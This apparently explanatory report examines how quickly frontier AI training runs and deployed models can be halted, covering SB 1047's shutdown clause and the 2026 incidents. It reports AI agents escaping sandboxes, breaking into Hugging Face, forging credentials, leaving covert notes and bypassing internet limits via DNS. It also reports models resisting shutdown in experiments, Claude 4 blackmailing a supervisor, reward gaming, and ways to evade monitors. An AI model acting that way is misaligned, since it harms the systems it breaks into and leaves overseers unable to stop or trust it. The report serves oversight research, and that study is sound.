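# Whether Frontier AI Training Runs and Deployed Models Could Be Halted Within Hours

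## What has to stop, and what counts as stopped?

The press and lawmakers call any mechanism for halting an AI system quickly an "AI kill switch". The idea comes from industrial safety, where automatic systems stop a refinery or a chemical plant once conditions turn hazardous. Two events made it a political issue in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on an order from the US government. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to contain them. By November, policymakers had proposed making kill switches compulsory, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026).

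Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Halting one means stopping its computation, whether or not anyone keeps the model itself. According to the popular explanation in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), this is difficult because a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". That is true, but it is only part of the difficulty.

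### Chips, weights and copies

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. Nearly everything that distinguishes it from other models is in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are data, so anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do many multiplications in parallel. Cloud companies and developers install them in servers, connect the servers into clusters with fast internal networks, and house the clusters in data centers.

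A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. In each cycle, every chip processes a share of the data, the chips exchange results, and the weights change slightly. The chips work in step, repeating this cycle for weeks or months. Hardware often fails at this scale, so the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the run can restart. If the run is halted, the developer loses only the work done after the last checkpoint and still has a usable model on disk.

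Some training runs now span more than one building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data center design, Fairwater, that can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs on one network, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says a network of such sites supports a single job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two linked sites roughly 700 miles apart. Cutting the power at one site would leave the other's chips on. A stop command sent through the control plane, the software that starts, stops and authorizes jobs on a cloud or cluster, should reach both.

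A training run is also less of a single process than it used to be. Microsoft lists pre-training (learning from bulk data), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and synthetic data generation as separate workloads with different needs. Reinforcement learning matters most here, because the model may already be acting on computers while it trains. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a training run of May 8, 2026, in which an agent was blocked from the internet but given a task that required it. The agent attacked the server that supplied software packages to try to get out. Nobody had deployed that model, so halting its training would also have halted the misbehaving agent.

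Running a finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. A developer with millions of users runs many identical copies of its model, each loaded into the memory of a group of chips, and software spreads the requests among them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, reports that the company served Claude through its own programming interface, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. Withdrawing a model served this way means cutting off access through every channel and shutting down every copy.

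Inference also needs far less computing power than training. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that many more sites could run a dangerous system than could have trained it, and that these sites are smaller and harder to spot.

### What a halt leaves behind

A chatbot does nothing between messages, whereas an agent is a model with tools that let it act on computers over many steps. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines agents as doing this with little or no human oversight. Halting inference prevents further commands but doesn't undo the earlier ones. An account that the agent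 opened stays open, and a program that it started on a server keeps running, because an ordinary program doesn't need an AI model to run.

The July incident showed how much can be left over after a run is stopped. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs on July 19. In the first hours of July 20 they terminated six groups of running programs that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had also created. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim, reports rebuilding compromised machines and replacing stolen credentials. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* lists four affected accounts on four outside services.

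Another agent can use leftovers of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Ending the earlier agents' runs would not have prevented this if the key material had remained. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containment, which halts an incident, from threat neutralization, which removes its cause. He argues that if responders relax containment without neutralizing the threat, conditions return to what they were before.

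A halt also does not delete the weights. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began to re-encrypt them. Keeping the weights makes sense because investigators may need to study the model, and it makes a mistaken halt easy to undo. But a restart remains possible as long as the weights exist, and a developer that deletes its own copy achieves little if others already have one.

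The stop can therefore be dated in several ways. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 and had blocked new launches by July 20. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload on the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference related to the model that had driven most of the intrusion, along with its derivatives. It then found one more checkpoint of the same family, in light use, and shut it down on July 29. The break-in could be called halted on July 19 or 20, but the model itself was not fully stopped until July 29, ten days after the shutdown began.

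Shutting down an AI system can itself cause harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple appeal to an off switch assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that it runs on components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. Song and colleagues give driving as an example of a task that another system must take over when the AI shuts down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a design rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. A hospital or power company that cannot work without a model makes that model harder to shut down.

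### The time to halt

How long a halt takes is the sum of five delays:

time to halt = detect + decide + reach + execute + verify

Detecting means that a person notices a problem or an alarm goes off. Deciding means that someone with the authority to stop the system concludes that they should. Reaching means getting hold of whoever controls the system, which takes no time if the decider is at the console but may take days if the copies run at an unknown company abroad. Executing means stopping the system, and verifying means checking that no copy still runs. Each later section gives evidence on one or more of these delays.

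Gruetzemacher's sequence for handling an incident is similar and follows the standard one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: detection, verification, containment, neutralization, recovery. His verification comes before the response and seems to mean confirming that the incident is real, so it belongs under "decide" in the sum above. The check at the end is a separate step and, judging by the July 29 checkpoint, can be the slowest.

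The five delays can overlap. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted after July, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff can then keep deciding what to do after the system has stopped. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would still raise the question of who has the authority to stop it. Under the paper's definition, control exists only where someone can notice that things have gone badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what was decided, and would face consequences for failing to act.

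Whether a given total time to halt is fast enough depends on how fast the system acts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires detection and intervention together to be quicker than the AI system's safety-relevant actions. Where they are not, the operator should slow the system down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. The Hugging Face timeline allows a rough test. On July 11 the agents first extracted internal settings from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC, and live credentials were on their message board 26 minutes later. The first confirmed command they ran on such a machine came at 16:07, almost eleven and a half hours after the first extraction. A halt within six hours would have been too late to protect the credentials but early enough to prevent nearly everything else. A halt within hours is therefore a reasonable target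 for an intrusion like this one, provided that someone also cancels the credentials.

### Who holds the switch

Much of the disagreement about kill switches comes from people imagining different situations. It helps to keep three apart.

If a cooperating developer controls every copy of a model, it can stop them all through software without contacting anyone else. The slow parts are noticing a problem, deciding to stop, and checking that the stop worked.

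If the developer will not or cannot act, someone else has to. Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed-weight model (one whose weights the developer does not publish), adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. The license gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The hardware is in a specific place, but the developer cannot switch the agent off and the firm does not know that it should.

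Authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can shut it down, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Even a willing government therefore cannot stop copies of a model running on hardware that nobody has located. Open-weight models can create this problem from the day of release, because anyone may download them.

The Brown paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs, from the most precise to the costliest.

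| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it does, or no human watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
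| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | One missed path is a problem, the parties are many, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

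Rung 1 is the same as the "detect" delay and halts nothing by itself. If the developer cooperates, rungs 2 and 3 may be enough. The upper rungs are for cases where the developer will not or cannot act, but rungs 4 and 6 don't work on copies with no known address. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

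The paper gives four reasons why responders might find themselves at the top. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The paper argues that a capable adversarial system could cause all four together on purpose, by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or compromising the computers that would carry it out. No one has shown that the July agents had this aim, but Axios reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and such interference could begin with that kind of access.

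The ladder is a more reliable guide to who has to act than to how much harm the action does, because a higher rung is not always blunter than a lower one. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe both surgical and blunt interventions at every level from hardware to software. A network operator can block a single address or whole ranges of them, and someone with control of the hardware can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Disconnecting one rack of servers, a rung 4 action, may well disturb fewer people than withdrawing a popular model from all its customers, which is rung 3.

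CSET calls the party with technical control over a given switch its "intervention owner" and stresses that this need not be the developer. Before issuing an order, officials would have to establish where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to confirm that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or cut off an account. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several switches at once, each with a different owner whom officials would have to find and persuade.

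## What did California's SB 1047 mean by "full shutdown"?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to have a kill switch capable of a "full shutdown". State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The legislature rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" several times before the final vote, largely to settle whose copies of a model a developer had to be able to stop.

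### The final definition

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

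Full shutdown meant "the cessation of operation of all of the following":

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all "covered model derivatives" controlled by a developer

Derivatives included unmodified copies, so the definition covered every identical copy that a developer runs to serve its users. They also included copies combined with other software, which would describe most agents. A developer that stopped every copy but kept the weights on disk would have complied. The definition did not cover a program that an agent had left running on someone else's server, because the program was not a model.

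The derivative clause covered a copy whose fine-tuning stayed under the operations limit but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that left out a copy that the developer had fine-tuned for less. This looks like a drafting error, since the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. A court might also have held that a copy fine-tuned for less was still a covered model in its own right.

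SB 1047 required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training. That timing makes sense for models that act on computers while they train, like the one that attacked a package server in OpenAI's run of May 8, 2026. But no copies of the model exist before training, so the developer would have to extend the shutdown capability to every later deployment. The bill required the developer to re-evaluate its safeguards only once a year.

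SB 1047 let each developer decide what would trigger a full shutdown. The developer had to write a safety protocol describing "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", and then implement the protocol as written.

A developer shutting down a model would also have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The clause mentioned "particular covered model derivatives", so a developer could presumably have kept one copy running for a hospital network while it stopped the rest. The bill had no rule for cases where the hospital needed the dangerous copy, and the clause did not require anyone to prepare a replacement beforehand.

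### The duty on computing clusters

A separate section of the bill would have required companies that rent out computing power to be able to carry out a shutdown too. It covered clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a little under twelve days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check who the customer was and keep records. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models it controlled. This clause was broader than the developer's duty in one respect, because it applied to any model the customer controlled, whether or not it was a covered model. It could have mattered if a developer refused to shut down a model or was no longer able to.

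The operator had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the final text named no event that would require it to do so. A developer that trained on its own machines had no outside operator. The penalties were also small, at most $50,000 for an operator's first violation.

### How the wording changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the early duty as a full shutdown "or a 'kill switch'". At that stage, the duty applied only to developers that could not certify in advance that their model lacked hazardous capabilities. That draft would also have let courts order a full shutdown or deletion of the weights after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text gave courts a general power to issue injunctions and mentioned neither remedy.

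The early definition was also much wider. The California Legislature's marked-up draft of June 5, 2024 shows that "full shutdown" had previously meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person".

The phrase "a person" in the definition was ambiguous. It could mean the person doing the shutdown, in which case a developer answered only for its own machines, or it could mean anyone, in which case the developer had to be able to stop copies on other people's computers. The difference is small for a closed-weight model, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot stop the copies that other people download. Under the broader reading, such a developer could not have built the required shutdown capability, so it could not lawfully have begun training a covered model whose weights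 it meant to release. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open-source models feared only closed models could meet the requirement.

The June 5 amendments replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. They also exempted models obtained under a standard license, meaning one that the licensor neither grants case by case nor negotiates separately. Open-weight models usually come with such licenses.

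Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gave a new definition with the same three-part structure as the final one. Here "controlled by a developer" applied only to the derivatives, and full shutdown meant stopping "any of" the three items. A developer able to halt training but not its deployed copies could have argued that this met the definition. The final text changed "any" to "all" and limited the model, as well as the derivatives, to those controlled by a developer.

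The committee's amendments also removed the exemption for models certified as safe. The duty then applied to the developer of every covered model, but it extended to fewer copies.

The cluster clause also changed. In June, it required operators to be able to stop only the resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. By July, it covered resources used to "train or operate" customers' models, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The early drafts required this capability "in the event of an emergency", but the final text omitted that phrase.

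### The argument over open weights

Supporters insisted that the bill had dealt with the objection about open-weight models. The Assembly committee wrote that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that the shutdown duty does not cover copies used by other people, because the developer does not control them. In September, Wiener also said that developers need only shut down models in their possession, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024).

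Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in August that the company remained concerned about SB 1047's effect on "open source innovation". One critic quoted by MLex thought the bill could slow or stop the release, or even the training, of open models.

The shutdown clause could no longer have had that effect, but another clause might have. The bill barred developers from making a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill's main safeguard for open-weight models therefore applied when a developer decided whether to release them.

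The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the bill from the other side in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He held that the early wording had never covered copies held by other people and that the June change only made this explicit, but he still disliked the result. He argued that open-weight models cannot meet the safety need behind the clause, and that the bill exempted them for that reason. He was right about the consequence, but a duty that no open-weight developer could perform would have amounted to a ban on publishing covered models. If legislators wanted a ban, it would have been better to propose one openly.

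### The text as an engineering requirement

The bill required developers to be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown but did not say how quickly that was. It specified times for other duties, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish a changed protocol, and requiring cluster operators to keep records for seven years. "Promptly" also applied only to enacting the shutdown, so it arguably covered reaching the systems, shutting them down and perhaps verifying the result. The bill left the time needed to notice a problem and decide on a response to the developer's protocol.

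SB 1047 never became law, but OpenAI's ten-day shutdown in July 2026 is a useful test case. The last checkpoint the company stopped would probably have been a covered model or a derivative, and nothing in the bill settles whether ten days counts as prompt.

The bill did not require a shutdown drill, but it did require some evidence of compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual compliance statement describing any testing done to support it. The auditor could have asked to see the switch work, but a well-written procedure might have been enough. In their summary, the bill's supporters present it as a merit that the bill does not prescribe specific ways to perform a full shutdown. The shutdown clause also did not require that the model be unable to reach or disable the switch.

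Enforcement would have been weak until a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, because only then could developers have been fined for a faulty shutdown capability. Before then, the state attorney general could have sought a court order. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

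Suppose a developer trains a covered model, publishes the weights, and sells access to the model through its own site and two clouds. On Cloud A, the developer rents machines and runs the model itself. Cloud B runs the model on its own machines under license and sells access to its own customers. Someone unconnected with the developer or either cloud has downloaded the weights.

| Where the copy runs | Developer's duty | Cluster operator's duty |
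|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Reached | None, because there is no customer |
| Cloud A, run by the developer | Reached | Reached if the developer uses enough computing power there to train a covered model |
| Cloud B, run by the cloud company | Unclear, depends on who "controls" the copy | Probably not reached, because the cloud company is not its own customer |
| Downloaded copy | Not reached | Reached only on a rented cluster, and only if the user has training-scale computing power |

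Cloud B is the hard case because the bill did not define control, and a license that lets the developer withdraw the model on demand might or might not count as control. The June draft had expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", which clearly covered Cloud A, but the final text dropped the phrase.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so most downloaded or stolen copies would have fallen below the cluster threshold. The bill required the developer to report the theft or "escape" of a model's weights within 72 hours, but it did not require anyone to be able to stop a copy running on a thief's own hardware. The shutdown duty was therefore strongest for copies that a cooperative developer could have stopped anyway.

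### The veto and SB 53

SB 1047 passed its final votes 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, excerpted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

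Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. In July 2025 he accepted an amendment that would have required large developers to state whether they could perform a full shutdown in a critical incident, without requiring them to have that capability. It would have applied only to developers that kept control of their model because, as the committee explained, an open-weight model cannot be fully shut down "under any circumstance".

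The Assembly rewrote the bill on September 5, according to the legislature's analysis of the final version (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), contains neither a shutdown duty for developers nor the July disclosure rule.

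The remaining requirement is that the largest developers publish and follow a safety framework describing, among other things, how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The framework does not have to mention shutdown, but a developer that promises in it to shut a model down under certain conditions must keep that promise.

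## How fast can a developer stop a training run?

SB 1047 called for a "prompt" shutdown but did not define "prompt". For a training run, the stop command should take effect within a minute or so. But finding every job that belongs to the run can take days, because a model still in training may also be running as an agent, being evaluated and helping to train other models.

### Cancelling the job

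Engineers start and cancel a training run through a scheduler, a program that assigns a cluster's machines to jobs. When they cancel a run, the scheduler signals the training program on every machine to exit and, after a short grace period, kills any process still running. Kubernetes, for example, allows 30 seconds by default. The chips then go idle, and the site's electricity use drops abruptly, which can cause trouble on the grid. The run loses only its work since the last checkpoint.

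An engineer can save a new checkpoint before stopping a run, but in an emergency it makes sense to skip this because little work would be lost. Suppose each save takes *s* minutes, the run saves every *T* minutes, and hardware failures interrupt it every *M* minutes on average. Saving then takes up a fraction *s/T* of the time. Each failure destroys *T/2* minutes of work on average, which is a fraction *T/(2M)* of the time. The total waste is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). If saving takes two minutes and a failure occurs every four hours, the run should save about every 31 minutes, and an emergency stop would lose about a quarter of an hour of computing on average. Developers already design large runs to survive sudden interruptions like this.

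In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to game its training rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning it again.

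A tightly synchronized run is easy to stop by accident, because no chip can start the next cycle until all of them have delivered their results. If a rack of servers loses power, the other chips wait for its results until the software times out and the run crashes. In a run that spans two sites, cutting the power at one would probably stall the other too.

Switching off hardware may only interrupt a training run. Hardware fails so often that developers automate restarts, and the software treats a rack that someone deliberately switched off like any other failure. It may restart the run from the last checkpoint on spare machines. To keep the run stopped, someone has to cancel the job itself and prevent both staff and automated systems from resubmitting it.

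### Runs in which the model acts

In reinforcement learning with tools, many copies of the model attempt tasks at the same time, each with a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs the copy's commands. Grading software scores the results, and the training program uses the scores to change the weights. The copies then receive the new weights and the cycle repeats. If an engineer kills only the training program, the model stops learning, but the copies may continue their current tasks. In an emergency, stopping the copies is more urgent than stopping the learning. They may also behave worse than a released model, since a model in development may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

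The sandboxes may also share services, so separate runs can affect each other. On May 12, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note on the company's software package server asking for a missing file. Stopping that run would not have removed the note, and OpenAI reports that a day later other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

Cleaning the server did not solve the problem either. OpenAI wiped the notes by bringing a rebuilt server online on July 6, but two days later, agents running a model that had trained while the notes were available found a new way to leave them. The model had probably learned to look for such channels. If so, the behavior was stored in its weights and would have survived any restart from a recent checkpoint. This is a reason to restart from an older checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February.

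Cancelling a training run does not stop other jobs that use the model. Evaluation teams may be testing its checkpoints, employees may be using it as an agent, and other models may be learning from its outputs. The checkpoint that OpenAI shut down only on July 29 shows how easily such a job can be overlooked. In August the company was still building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task, so its responders probably had to track them down piecemeal in July.

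### The stops of 2026

OpenAI made emergency stops in July and September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused inference in its research clusters for frontier runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The company restored restricted code execution "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. The pause would have stopped almost any reinforcement learning run with tools, because such a run cannot continue without inference.

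On September 20, an agent in a reinforcement learning run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and communicated with an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that an automated monitor detected this. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then widened the pause to tool-enabled work on its most capable models, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*.

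Accounts of how well this worked differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ran under a headline saying that OpenAI's "kill switch failed". OpenAI says it contained the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both could be true if staff ended the run by some other means. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training on October 1, so it evidently thought they needed work.

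The pause that OpenAI announced on August 18 was planned. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release so that it could strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The announcement describes the pause in the past tense, so it had probably ended by then. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

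OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" the run that day, but the earlier announcement called it "planned." If the run had not begun before the hold, OpenAI only postponed it, and the hold provides no evidence about how quickly anyone can stop a run of that size.

Anthropic's pause was also planned, but it applied to reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which a model trains. In late July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic then paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models. The pause lasted several weeks, and some environments were still paused on August 31. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training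 following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's own wording. A developer can remove risky environments from a run and keep training on the rest, and Anthropic does not say whether any whole run stopped.

The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that each company had stopped only the parts of its pipeline that it couldn't trust. That seems right, and it means the long pauses reveal almost nothing about how fast a developer can stop a run, because a company that plans a pause can let each job reach a convenient point before ending it.

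Neither company's account of the summer pauses gives how long it took to stop a training run, and The Straits Times and The Tribune give only dates for September. The closest thing to a measurement is in OpenAI's technical report, which records that responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 UTC on July 19 but not when the last one ended.

### Does it matter what the model does?

An ordinary cancellation does not require the model's cooperation, because the scheduler kills the program regardless of what the model is writing. The model's behavior starts to matter when shutdown depends on something the model can influence, as it did in several experiments in 2025 and 2026.

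Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes and criticizes their results. Schlatter's team gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a script that would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

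Explicit instructions reduced resistance to shutdown, but by different amounts in different models. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3 but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the prompt clarified that they should comply even if it interrupted their task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt said that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance can be difficult to eliminate.

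Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed this reading. They tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared completely when they explained that the models should carry out the shutdown by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they told a model it was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. The second result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, because a model trying to survive should have resisted more on learning that it was about to be wiped and replaced.

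Thorstad adds that the original result is unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also objects that the study covers one harmless task and that the problem is largely with Grok 4. The objection about Grok 4 is only partly right, because it stands out when the prompt asks for compliance, but without that request the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time. The other ten models resisted less, which is not very reassuring if resistance grows with capability, though thirteen models and one task are too few to tell whether it does.

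Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the result of a separate experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4. The model had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that results like this show resistance in some current systems and situations, but he denies that they give much reason to expect resistance in cases where the model's actions would lead to a catastrophe.

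There is also a theoretical reason to expect an AI to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, even if it has no fear of death.

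One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies involve rejecting this. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working and still prefer to stop when told to. It is an open question whether training reliably produces agents like that, and the Grok 4 figures suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

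The dispute about motives matters less for designing a shutdown procedure than it might seem. A model can defeat a stop that depends on it whether it misunderstands an instruction or wants to keep running. The July agents could have done so without any interest in survival. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says their behavior was a by-product of trying to solve the tests, but a stop command sent through that cluster's management software would still have passed through a system the agents controlled.

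### Stopping the model from outside

The remedy is an out-of-band stop, a stop command sent by a route that the AI system cannot reach or alter. Pulling a plug by hand is one example. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a software system, announced in November 2026, that comes closer to this than instructing the model does. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

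ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job. Every job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which it attaches to each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, checks that the job is still authorized before fulfilling each request. If a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, the engine rejects the request and the job receives no more output. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent authorizations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to cut this delay to zero.

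The check runs outside the job, so an agent cannot get around it by altering the job's code or ignoring an instruction. The Insider reports that if a fault or an attacker disables Control Room, all model requests fail until it is working again. This already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the rest within days. Any outage therefore also halts the company's own research, which gives its staff a reason to run jobs outside the system.

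The job's own code continues to run after the stop. The system also cannot stop a job that never registered, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it. Blocking requests when Control Room fails protects against an attacker who crashes it, but not against one who forges an authorization. Such forgery is plausible, since the July agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server.

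An out-of-band stop also does nothing until someone or something triggers it. OpenAI's monitors can now send Control Room a stop command themselves, but only in response to activity they detect. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI risks, reported in October that they had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the patches.

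OpenAI has also tried to rely less on a fast stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that developers should, for now, train frontier models with no live internet access. An agent that can't reach the internet can do less damage in the 35 seconds before its output stops, or in the hours before anyone notices. This works only if the separation holds, and in OpenAI's own tests before the October restart, agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed those weaknesses and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

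## How fast can a deployed model be withdrawn from every cloud?

A developer can stop its own training run without outside help. A deployed model is harder to stop because it runs in several companies' data centers and inside other firms' products. The best test so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Public access ended for everyone about four and a half hours later. The technical change was probably the smaller part of that delay, since a change to a cloud's access rules can spread worldwide in minutes.

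### How a model goes out of service

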